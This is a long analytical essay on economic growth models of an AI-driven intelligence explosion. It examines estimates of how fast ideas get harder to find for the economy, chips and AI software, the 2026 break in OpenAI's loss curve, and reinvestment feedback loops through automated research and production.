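Whether growth explodes could depend on how much of β comes from the burden of knowledge and how much from fishing out. Suppose that λ is 1 and that human research has a β of 1.2, of which 0.3 comes from the burden of knowledge and 0.9 from fishing out. Machines that escaped the burden entirely would have a β of 0.9, and growth would explode. If the whole 1.2 came from fishing out, machines would have the same β as humans, and growth would fade. We can estimate only the total from the rate of past progress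 by human researchers, so the estimate may be too high for machines, and we can't tell from the same data by how much.

Aghion and colleagues also offer a more hopeful conjecture. If machines handled all the imitation and learning, people could concentrate on creating new product lines, and ideas might even become easier to find.

### More researchers or better ones

In the fixed-computing model, better software increases the number of AI researchers that can run but doesn't make them smarter. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that nobody who uses such a model has yet modelled an explosion in intelligence. He suggests treating this result as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

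This could be a large omission. Chan and colleagues observe that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Forethought argues that new abilities have done much more to make AI useful than cheaper versions of old ones. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones tries to quantify the "marginal returns to intelligence", which depend partly on how many research tasks AI performs and how strong the bottlenecks are.

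Chan and colleagues include gains in ability by assuming that they work like extra researchers, in direct proportion to A. They call this assumption "potentially questionable", and the threshold depends on it. Suppose instead that effective research input is

R = C·A^m

where m is above 1 if better software improves research by more than the extra copies alone would. The exponent on A becomes 1 + mλ − β, and growth explodes if mλ is greater than β. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.6, the case that fades in the table, any m above 1.2 would produce an explosion. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, an m below about 0.83 would prevent one.

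Modellers have good reason to count researchers anyway, because there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and the same programs' odds of beating a particular opponent have risen exponentially. Growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may not be on the other. A singularity would appear on both, because if a number passes every finite level, so does its logarithm.

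Counting researchers also leaves out the computing power they need for experiments. AI researchers test their ideas on the same kinds of chips that they themselves run on, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat computing power for research as a separate input.

λ and β may also change as software improves. Forethought expects r to fall eventually, reaching zero when software gets as much as is physically possible out of a fixed set of chips. It sees no good reason to think that this limit is just above human ability, since humans are probably just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. Progress could therefore accelerate for a long time if r starts above 1, but this does not establish how much software would improve before r fell to 1. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested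 these equations mainly on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, far more slowly than software would in an intelligence explosion.

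## Estimating how much harder ideas are getting to find

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps speeding up only when r, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1. Most estimates of r divide the rate at which a technology has improved by the rate at which the research behind it has grown. The disagreement is mostly about what to count as research.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

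On a steady path, the growth of research input just offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If research input grows at the rate g_R, this means that λg_R = βg, and so

r = λ/β = g/g_R

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and recommends it for rough estimates. The paper applies it to the American economy, using total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour) as the measure of A. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent, so r is about 0.27. At that value, doubling research input eventually raises productivity by about 21 per cent.

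The calculation assumes that the growth rate g is steady. The ratio underestimates r if g is still rising, because the extra research hasn't had its full effect yet, and overestimates it if g is falling. According to the equation for new ideas, growth closes the gap to its steady path at a rate of about βg. With β at 3.1 and productivity growing at 1.4 per cent a year, closing half the gap takes 16 years. For software whose efficiency triples every year, with β at 1, it takes about eight months. The assumption is therefore easier to defend for AI than for a whole economy, as long as research hasn't changed drastically in the past year or so.

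The method also assumes that R includes everything that drove the improvement. If a field borrows ideas from other fields, or its researchers get better equipment, the method counts the resulting gains as the work of the field's own researchers.

Even with perfect data, the ratio does not give λ and β separately. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 implies the same steady growth as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.85. We don't need the separate values to determine whether growth explodes, but we do need them to estimate when, because the date depends on λ − β.

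### Three thousand per cent more research, or hardly any effect

The best-known estimates come from Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They looked for cases with data over time on both a technology's growth and the research behind it. For the whole American economy, they divided investment in intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated men, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired. Assuming λ is 1, they found a β of about 3.1, or an r of 0.32.

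For computer chips they found a β of only about 0.2. Keeping chip density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. But density doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling raised the research needed for the next one by only about 14 per cent. In the economy as a whole, a single doubling of productivity would raise the research needed for the next one 8.6-fold. Ideas for improving chips did get harder to find, and the field is often cited as proof that ideas in general are, but the difficulty grew slowly compared with the progress. The resulting r of 5 is far above the threshold.

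Other technologies could have given different answers, but Bloom and colleagues left some out because they could not measure the research behind them. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but couldn't construct a data series on research that covered electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data for the American economy and found a more basic problem. Productivity and research input both rose fairly smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974. Because the two series move together so closely, 67 years of data help separate λ from β only about as much as three independent observations would. Their best fit has a β of 5.4 and a λ of 1.3, with standard errors of 2.5 and 0.8. The ratio λ/β can be estimated much more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but only if we assume λ is positive.

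When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six of them. They conclude that the figures provide only weak evidence that measured research affected productivity at all. A large β offsetting a large increase in research would produce steady growth, but so would a λ close to zero if productivity rose for reasons unconnected to the number of researchers. In the second case, adding millions of machine researchers would achieve very little. There are good reasons outside this dataset to believe that research matters.

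Some economists have estimated the exponents separately by counting patents. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists studies in which λ ranges from 0.10 to 0.85, mostly below 0.5, and φ from 0.02 to 1.44. Those φ values would put β between 0.98 and below zero, far from 3.1. But β estimated from patents is not comparable with β estimated from productivity, because a patent does not represent a fixed percentage gain in productivity, and changes in patent law can alter the count even when research does not change.

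The low values of λ deserve more attention. In the forecast described in the previous section, Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Lowering λ to 0.4 while keeping their r makes the wait for a singularity three and a half times as long.

### Software improves faster than the economy

For software, A usually means efficiency, or how much less computing power a program needs to reach the same performance. Erdil and colleagues study Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, between 2013 and 2024. They convert its Elo rating into efficiency using tests of how much stronger the engine gets with more computing time. A gain of about 100 points corresponds to a doubling of computing power. Their estimates of r for chess engines and computer vision are around 1, several times the figure for the whole economy, though some are based on little data.

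Forethought compares progress in AI software with growth in the number of human researchers in the field. Its measures of progress vary a lot. Efficiency doubled every 15 or 16 months in image recognition, every four months in the game of Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota. Forethought cites a doubling time of eight months for the efficiency of training language models, with a 95 per cent interval of five to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months, but that fall includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settles on a doubling time of six months for efficiency in both training and running models.

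A six-month doubling time means a fourfold gain each year, so r is above 1 unless research input grows more than fourfold a year. Forethought concludes that the number of researchers has probably grown more slowly than that, which supports the case for an explosion.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get a lower figure by counting more inputs. They include human researchers and the computing power used for experiments and for running AI researchers, and weight the growth of each of the three inputs by its share of research spending. The weights come from a standard result in economics. If a company spends its money as efficiently as possible, 1% growth in an input that takes a third of the budget raises research effort by a third of a per cent.

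Suppose staff take a third of the budget and double each year, while chips take the rest and grow 3.3-fold a year. These figures are plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models, that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and that the total stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year. Research input then grows 2.8-fold a year. If efficiency triples each year, r is 1.07. Counting only staff would give 1.58, because all the progress from extra experiments would be attributed to the researchers.

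Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth for both efficiency and research input, so their r is 1. They call this a rough calibration. No company publishes how it divides its research budget, and there are no public data on spending to run AI researchers.

(An r that counts chips describes what happens when researchers and chips grow together. If only the researchers multiply, the result also depends on how well they can replace experiments, which is a separate problem.)

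### How fast is AI software improving?

Estimates of the numerator can look more certain than they are, because similar figures for different quantities do not confirm one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of how long efficiency takes to double. The first, eight months, is based on the computing power needed for training. The second, six months, is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third, seven and a half months, is based on the falling price of using open models, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed.

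The table uses estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, and calculates r for research input that doubles or triples each year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research input doubles | r if research input triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5× | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5× | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3× | 1.6 | 1.0 |
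| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10× | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, teaches it to predict text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions, reason and use tools, so an estimate that leaves them out probably understates progress. I would not average the table's rows, because they measure different things. But a confident claim that r is above 1, or below it, is hard to defend when an ordinary disagreement about either input changes the answer.

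The same uncertainty about r affects Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion about today's AI. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If r is 1, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for progress to accelerate without extra people or chips. They estimate that the gain since coding agents appeared has been about 9 per cent a point, and rising, so the feedback is not yet strong enough. If r is 1.7, a gain of 9 per cent would already be enough.

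### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements work much better in large models than in small ones. This inflates estimates of r if a company discovers a method, builds a much larger model and then credits the whole gain to the method. In an explosion driven by software alone, the larger model would not be available.

Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report, gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company trains one model in 2025 with 10^25 calculations and a better one in 2026 with three times as many. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 calculations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 calculations, the 2025 methods could match the resulting model with 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain at a fixed scale is 2.5-fold.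 Since r depends on the logarithm of the gain, this correction lowers r by about a quarter, enough to take it from 1.3 to 1.

Davidson expects the correction to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. This is reasonable for figures from inside the companies, but less so for the published estimates, some of which compare models built many years apart. The first two rows of the table suggest that scale can matter a good deal, since measured progress in pretraining is 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

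Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of public model-building recipes and public collections of training text, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

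In the model, a better way to filter text counts as an idea, but collecting more text is closer to buying an input. If much of the twelvefold gain came from larger collections, r for ideas alone would be lower. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that model research was unimportant, since much of it went into making very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test on small models doesn't measure. They cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers might be well suited to improving data, because they could try many versions and measure the results.

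### Whose research counts, and how good is it?

Estimates of r can depend even more on how research input is measured than on how progress is measured. Suppose a new field has 100 researchers within a discipline of 10,000, and 100 more people join. Research input doubles when counting only the field, but rises by 1 per cent when counting the whole discipline. Erdil and colleagues describe the same choice for chess, where one could count the people who work on the best engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. Narrow counts tend to give a low r in young fields because they grow quickly from a small base.

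But a narrow count can also leave out the research that mattered most. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks, which had been researched outside chess for decades. AI research has also drawn on mathematics, chip design and ordinary software engineering. Estimates that ignore this outside research are too high if it grew faster than the number of AI researchers, and too low if it grew more slowly. In an explosion confined to AI software, that outside research might not speed up.

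Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming that research input has no effect, so in those cases the data don't show which measure is best.

The average quality of researchers may also have fallen as their number grew. Ekerdt and Wu argue that the people a field attracts as it expands may be less productive than those already in it. Dividing research spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, may not fully correct for this. If the number of researchers triples in a year while their average productivity falls by a fifth, effective research grows only 2.4-fold. If software efficiency triples in the same year, this adjustment raises r from 1 to 1.25.

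This error is unlikely to carry over to machines, because the millionth copy of an AI system is as able as the first. Estimates from human headcounts would then understate what automated research could achieve. But copies may duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would lower λ. Cunningham and colleagues set such differences aside by assuming that human researchers, AI researchers and experiments all combine into a single quantity of research effort, which is subject to the same difficulty in finding new ideas. Some assumption of this kind is needed to predict what machines will do from the history of human research, but it can't be tested against historical data.

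### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that seem to show AI research speeding up sharply. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that companies track progress by log-perplexity, also called loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. The post gives results for models going back to GPT-3.5, which scored about 0.99. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and later models have scored below 0.8 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026).

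Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed results from 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. All the models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Multiplying r by seven would be a mistake, partly because loss also falls when a company trains a larger model. One first has to subtract the effect of the extra computing power, and there is little public information about the size of training runs since 2024. One then has to divide by the growth of research input, so r stays the same if progress and research input both grow seven times as fast. Research input has also accelerated. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research computing power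 used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The formula r = g/g_R no longer applies, because growth is not on a steady path. A sudden change in research input is more useful for estimating λ. If R jumps before A has had time to change much, the growth rate rises in proportion to R^λ. A sevenfold acceleration would require seven times as much research if λ is 1, or 49 times as much if λ is 0.5. OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of AI-agent running time for each human workday in August. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, the agents would make research labour about four times as large. Unless the agents were much more productive than that, or experiments also grew very quickly, automation does not explain the whole break.

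gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may have fixed its problems, applied its accumulated ideas and caught up on computing power within a few months. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

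The data fit this story fairly well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time. If the research behind the recent models happened over the whole period, the rate should be averaged over the whole period too. Three and a quarter years at the old rate and nine months at the new one give an average fall in loss of about 0.05 a year, which is roughly twice the old rate, compared with seven times for the nine months alone.

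Some of the break may come from the measurement. The same blog reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the blog's author doubts this. It also notes that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during the period. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

Loss leaves out much of what makes a model useful in research. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, publishes the company's own loss curve and explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among downloadable models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about half as fast as they did for the best downloadable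 models overall (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent).

For the same reason, loss can improve suddenly without a similar change in ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss data break with their earlier trend while two capability indices do not. In a note on 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the capability indices seem a better guide to how much more research an AI system can do.

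A wider speed-up in AI would still be evidence about r. Davidson (2026) considers what to infer from evidence of faster AI progress in *Updates from METR report*, which predates OpenAI's figures. Either AI systems have added a lot of research effort, or a given amount of effort now produces more progress than expected. Only the second directly raises an estimate of r, so someone who doubts that AI has contributed much to research should become more confident that r is high. Davidson thinks AI did contribute a lot, so he raises his estimate of r only a little.

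That argument is sound if progress continues, but OpenAI's loss curve could have a third explanation, which is that old research and delayed training runs arrived together. In that case, loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog is gone. A company could also answer much of the question by training a model with its newest methods and the same amount of computing power it used a year earlier, then publishing the result alongside its spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers.

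## Reinvesting output in machines that do research

The software loop works with a fixed stock of chips, but a growing economy can buy more of them. Better ideas raise output, people invest part of that output in machines, and machines that can do research produce more ideas. Davidson and colleagues call this the economic feedback loop. The same loop operated for most of history, with people in place of machines.

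### When extra output fed more inventors

Before industrialisation, better farming methods mostly increased population rather than income per person. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) builds a model on this pattern. Land is fixed, so population grows until income per person falls to the level at which births and deaths balance. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 3 per cent more people. Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. Technology and population then both grow at rates proportional to population, which gives the hyperbolic path with ε = 1.

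The historical record roughly fits. World population was about 170 million in AD 1 and grew by about 0.06 per cent a year over the next two centuries. In 1800 it was 900 million and growing by 0.6 per cent a year, and in 1960 it was 3 billion and growing by 2 per cent. Across the whole series, which starts a million years ago, each extra billion people goes with about half a percentage point more growth per year. The early figures are rough, and many come from the historians McEvedy and Jones, who acknowledged that they sometimes guessed. But measurement error could hardly account for an increase this large.

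Kremer also considers whether technology could have accelerated without a growing population. φ would have to be about 4 to match the record. With that value, the doubling of technology after the Second World War should have made it improve eight times as fast, which did not happen. He also finds that among societies isolated from one another, those that started with more people had faster technological progress.

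Kremer argues that this pattern ended because people can have children only so fast, and once technology was improving quickly enough, population could not keep up and income per person began to rise. Higher incomes speed up population growth in poor societies, but in rich ones people have fewer children because parents' time is worth more and people spend longer in education. Extra output then stopped producing a matching number of extra inventors.

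Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their hyperbola shortly before this happened, and their date for infinite population has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. Roodman (2020) reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Yet Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. It had pulled ahead in the 1960s, when it grew by 2 per cent a year and the curve required only about 1.5 to 1.7 per cent. Someone comparing only total population with the forecast would therefore have missed the slowdown for at least 26 years.

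Roodman fitted a similar curve, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, output most likely becomes infinite around 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The curve fits the whole period well overall, but growth was faster than it predicts in the nineteenth century and has been slower since 1990. Until about 1800, output grew mainly because population did. Much of the fit therefore comes from a feedback loop between output and population that falling birth rates have since broken. The fit is better evidence that reinvestment can accelerate growth than that growth will explode around 2047.

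Roodman explains the acceleration with an example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input rises by the amount of output. After one generation there are two units of each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is 4. In the next generation, each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. After one more generation, output is 1,764. If technology had stayed at 1, output would only have doubled each generation.

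### Machines in place of people

Machines could restore the loop, because their number doesn't depend on how many children people want. Aghion and colleagues work through three cases.

Example 1 is their Type I economy, in which machines make all the goods (Y = AK) and technology improves at a steady rate. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose A starts at 0.4, people invest a quarter of output, and a twentieth of all machines wear out each year. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, output initially grows by 6 per cent a year. After 70 years A has doubled and output grows by 16 per cent a year, and after 140 years by 36 per cent. There is no singularity, because extra machines don't make technology improve faster.

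Example 2 reverses the roles. People make all the goods and machines do all the research:

Y = AL and dA/dt = K A^φ

A singularity here requires φ to be above zero. Suppose that ideas rise by 1 per cent. Output then rises by 1 per cent, which in time pays for 1 per cent more machines and therefore 1 per cent more research. But new ideas have become harder to find, which lowers their growth rate by β per cent. The extra research outweighs this only if β is below 1, that is, if φ is above zero. If φ is zero, growth is exponential, and if φ is negative, growth fades.

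The requirement is this strict because machines do not help to make machines. If goods production also used capital, 1 per cent more ideas would eventually lead to more than 1 per cent more machines, and growth could explode even with β above 1.

### Automating part of both

Example 3 allows for this. Machines do some of the work in both goods production and research, and people do the rest:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

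R = K^f S^(1−f)

S is the number of human researchers, and both S and L are constant. Aghion and colleagues follow a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira in interpreting α as the share of tasks in producing goods that machines do, and f as the share of research tasks that they do. The model assumes that all research is one sector, that people always invest the same share of output, and that plentiful machines can partly make up for a shortage of people. The last assumption may not be true if only people can do some essential tasks.

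Suppose again that ideas rise by 1 per cent. Output rises by 1 per cent, and investment gradually adds 1 per cent to the stock of machines. These machines raise output by another α per cent, which pays for α per cent more machines, and so on. The total increase in machines, in per cent, is

1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1−α)

With α at 0.4, that is about 1.67 per cent. Research input rises by f times as much, and each 1 per cent rise in research input eventually yields λ/β per cent more ideas. The original 1 per cent therefore comes back as a further increase of

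λf/((1−α)β) per cent

This number is the loop gain. If it is above 1, each round adds more than the one before and growth explodes. If it is below 1, each round adds less, and the initial effect of a discovery is multiplied by 1/(1 − gain) in total. A gain of 0.5, for example, doubles the effect but cannot sustain growth by itself.

Trammell and Korinek point out that a model of this kind also describes Kremer's world, with people in place of machines. Land is the input that cannot grow, so its share of output replaces 1 − α, and f is 1 because the growing population does all the research. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, the gain is 3.2 with a land share of a tenth, but only 0.97 with a land share of a third. So the population loop could have produced accelerating growth even if ideas were getting much harder to find, provided land's share of output was small enough.

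### The proof

Adding up rounds shows why the threshold should be at 1, but it isn't a proof, because actual rounds overlap and capital takes time to build. Aghion and colleagues published a proof in 2019, but Trammell found that its last step was wrong. They had multiplied the growth rates of A and K together and tried to show that the product must rise, using only the fact that one of the two grows faster than the other.

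That isn't enough information. Suppose machines do all the research and 90 per cent of goods tasks, with λ at 1 and β at 3.1. The product is then proportional to K^0.9 A^(−2.1), which rises only if K grows more than 2.3 times as fast as A.

Trammell supplied a correct proof, but Charles Jones, one of the chapter's authors, suspected that there was a simpler one and used the problem to test AI models. In December 2025, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found one, which Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, published the following month. (The note uses β for the automated share of research, which is f here.)

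Leave out wear and tear for now, and let b and c stand for everything constant, such as the saving rate and the number of human researchers. The model is then

dK/dt = c A K^α

dA/dt = b K^(λf) A^(1−β)

Each variable affects both its own growth and the other's. The trick is to replace them with k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β, which removes each variable's effect on itself:

dk/dt = (1−α)c a^n, where n = 1/β

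da/dt = βb k^m, where m = λf/(1−α)

Multiplying m by n gives the loop gain. The note continues by differentiating a second time, but it is quicker to divide the second equation by the first and integrate. This shows that once a and k are large, a^(n+1) is proportional to k^(m+1). Substituting for k gives

da/dt ∝ a^η, where η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

This is the hyperbolic equation again, so *a* reaches infinity in finite time if η is above 1. That requires m(n + 1) > m + 1, which simplifies to mn > 1.

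Wear and tear subtracts a fixed fraction of k each year. Jones's note argues that this cannot stop an explosion, because the losses grow only in proportion to k while the feedback grows faster. The same holds in the extreme case where wear is so heavy that nearly all investment goes into replacing old machines. Then k stays proportional to a^n, so da/dt is proportional to a^(mn). The exponent is the loop gain, and the threshold is still 1. Faster wear leaves the economy with fewer machines for each unit of output, which slows growth. But 1 per cent more output still supports 1 per cent more machines, and the loop gain depends only on these percentages.

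### How much automation would it take?

The table shows the loop gain for the American economy with different amounts of automation. It uses λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the estimate from Bloom and colleagues' data, so r is about 0.32. It also uses 0.6 for people's share of goods tasks, so α is 0.4.

| People's share of goods tasks | Machines do 25% of research | Machines do 50% of research | Machines do all research |
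|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.16 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.60 | 3.20 | 6.40 |

Automating all research without changing goods production gives a gain of only 0.53. For the gain to reach 1, people's share of goods tasks would also have to fall from 0.60 to 0.32, so machines would have to take over about 47 per cent of the goods tasks that people now do. If machines did only half of research, they would have to take over about 73 per cent of those tasks.

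In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) find the same threshold in a slightly different model, in which part of output goes directly into improving technology. Growth explodes if r plus the exponent on capital is above 1. With r at 0.32, an exponent just above 0.68 is enough. They conclude that growth could explode even if doubling all the machines, including those that replace workers, less than doubled output.

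As machines come close to doing all goods tasks, 1 − α approaches zero and the gain rises above 1 for any β, as long as machines do at least some research. Unlike in Example 1, the growing number of machines also speeds up technological progress. However hard ideas are to find, rapid growth in machines supplies enough extra research to keep technology improving, which makes the machines multiply faster.

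Strictly, this holds only if nothing else is scarce. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in output at just under 5 per cent. If it stayed at 5 per cent, the exponent on capital could not rise above 0.95. With λ at 1 and research fully automated, growth would still explode for any β below 20. With β at 3.1, it would explode even if machines did only about 16 per cent of research. If resources became a serious constraint, though, their share would rise and growth could eventually slow. Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of acceleration first.

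The claim that automating research alone is not enough depends on r, and economists have not settled on a value for it. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that r would be about 0.6 without the decline in researchers' average ability. Copies of an AI system would avoid that decline. If r is 0.6 and people still do 0.6 of goods tasks, fully automating research would bring the gain to exactly 1. With Erdil and colleagues' estimate of about 0.25, the gain would be 0.42.

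A different weakness of the 47 per cent figure is that it assumes automating a task permanently raises machines' share of the economy. Zeira's model implies that automation steadily raises both growth and capital's share of income. People have been automating work for two centuries, but Aghion and colleagues point out that neither rose steadily over most of the twentieth century. One possible reason is that people kept finding new tasks for workers. Another is that automated goods became cheap, so people spent a smaller share of their income on them. If either continues, machines would have to take over more than 47 per cent of today's tasks. Trammell and Korinek doubt that new tasks can protect labour forever, because once machines have every human ability, they can do the new tasks too.

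Even with a gain above 1, an explosion may be a long way off. Suppose machines do all the research and 80 per cent of goods tasks, which gives a gain of 1.6. If capital always kept pace with output, and ideas initially grew by 1.4 per cent a year, the singularity would come after about 38 years. But capital takes time to accumulate, so it falls behind output when growth explodes. In the version of the model where capital doesn't wear out, an economy on the explosive path with the same initial growth in ideas would take about 225 years to reach the singularity. Its output would already be growing by about 5 per cent a year at the start, so the economy would change dramatically long before the singularity.

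### Automating production or research first

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth sharply, but automating research alone might not.

When machines can make goods without people, they can also make more machines. Even with a land share of 5 per cent, output would then grow steadily at 20 times (1/0.05) the rate at which technology improves, compared with 1.5 times when capital's share is a third. If technology improved by 1 per cent a year, output would grow by 20 per cent a year instead of 1.5 per cent. This assumes that technology keeps improving at a steady rate. If a fixed number of human researchers had to produce all the new ideas, technological progress would slow, and eventually output growth would too.

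When machines do only the research, the economy still needs people to make goods, including the machines. Trammell and Korinek assume that the need for labour limits output to growing in proportion to A and the number of workers. The loop gain is then r, or about a third, and ideas grow at half the rate of population rather than a third of it. With population growing by 1 per cent a year, automated research would raise the growth rate of ideas from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year.

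That comparison is about the very long run, and the first few decades could look quite different. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of these chips has been doubling about every ten months. Information-processing equipment still accounts for less than 2 per cent of American output, so there is room for much more spending. With r at 0.32, ten times as much research would eventually double the level of technology, a gain that would take about 50 years at the recent American rate. Many people alive at the time would see an enormous change, even though growth would not explode.

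Automation might also soon spread from research to other sectors. AI researchers could bring forward the automation of production by working on robots and on software for other jobs. Rising wages would encourage this too. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots can do any job but at first cost too much to be worth building. As technology improves and ordinary capital accumulates, wages rise until robots are cheaper than workers, even if the robots themselves have not improved.

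Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI may come to need information that only economic activity can generate, such as records of what people learn on the job. Even software research would then eventually depend on output, and a company with millions of AI researchers might still have to wait for the rest of the economy to grow.

In data up to 2025, Trammell and Korinek found little sign that the loop through production was speeding up. Growth was not rising, information technology was not taking over the capital stock, and the supply chains for robots and computers showed little evidence that machines were starting to multiply by themselves. These findings are evidence against an explosion already under way in production, but much weaker evidence against one that starts in research, because AI could improve a great deal before there were enough new machines to show up in national accounts.

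## Adding up software, chips and the rest of research

The one-sector model uses a single r for all research, but estimates of r are about 1 for AI software, 5 for computer chips and 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. The model also leaves out that better software and better chips both let the same spending run more AI workers, which sets these workers apart from other machines. Davidson and colleagues therefore divide the economy into software research, chip research, general research and the production of goods, and let progress in one sector speed up the others.

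### How two technologies can keep each other going

Their simplest example has only two technologies, software (S) and chips (H, for hardware). Better chips speed up software research, and better software speeds up chip research. The two growth rates are

g_S = a H^p S^(−βS)

g_H = b S^q H^(−βH)

where a and b are constants. The exponents p and q measure the spillovers, p from chips to software and q from software to chips. If chips stopped improving, software progress would fade because βS is above zero. Chip progress would fade in the same way if software stopped improving.

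Together they can still explode. Let both βs be 0.5 and both spillovers 0.6. If chips improve by 1 per cent, software eventually improves by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2 per cent. That improves chips by another 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44 per cent, which is more than the original gain, so the next round is larger still. In general, growth explodes if

βS·βH < p·q

Only the product of the spillovers matters, so a strong effect in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other. If p is 2 and q is 0.2, a 1 per cent improvement in chips leads to a 4 per cent improvement in software, which leads to a 1.6 per cent improvement in chips.

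Evidence that software research has steeply diminishing returns would rule out an explosion in software on a fixed stock of chips, but not one in which software and chips improve together.

### Why the largest eigenvalue decides

When AIs do the research, progress in each technology also speeds up further progress in the same technology. Better software makes it possible to run more AI researchers, who work on both software and chips. Davidson and colleagues record these effects in a matrix, with a row for each technology being improved and a column for each technology contributing to the improvement.

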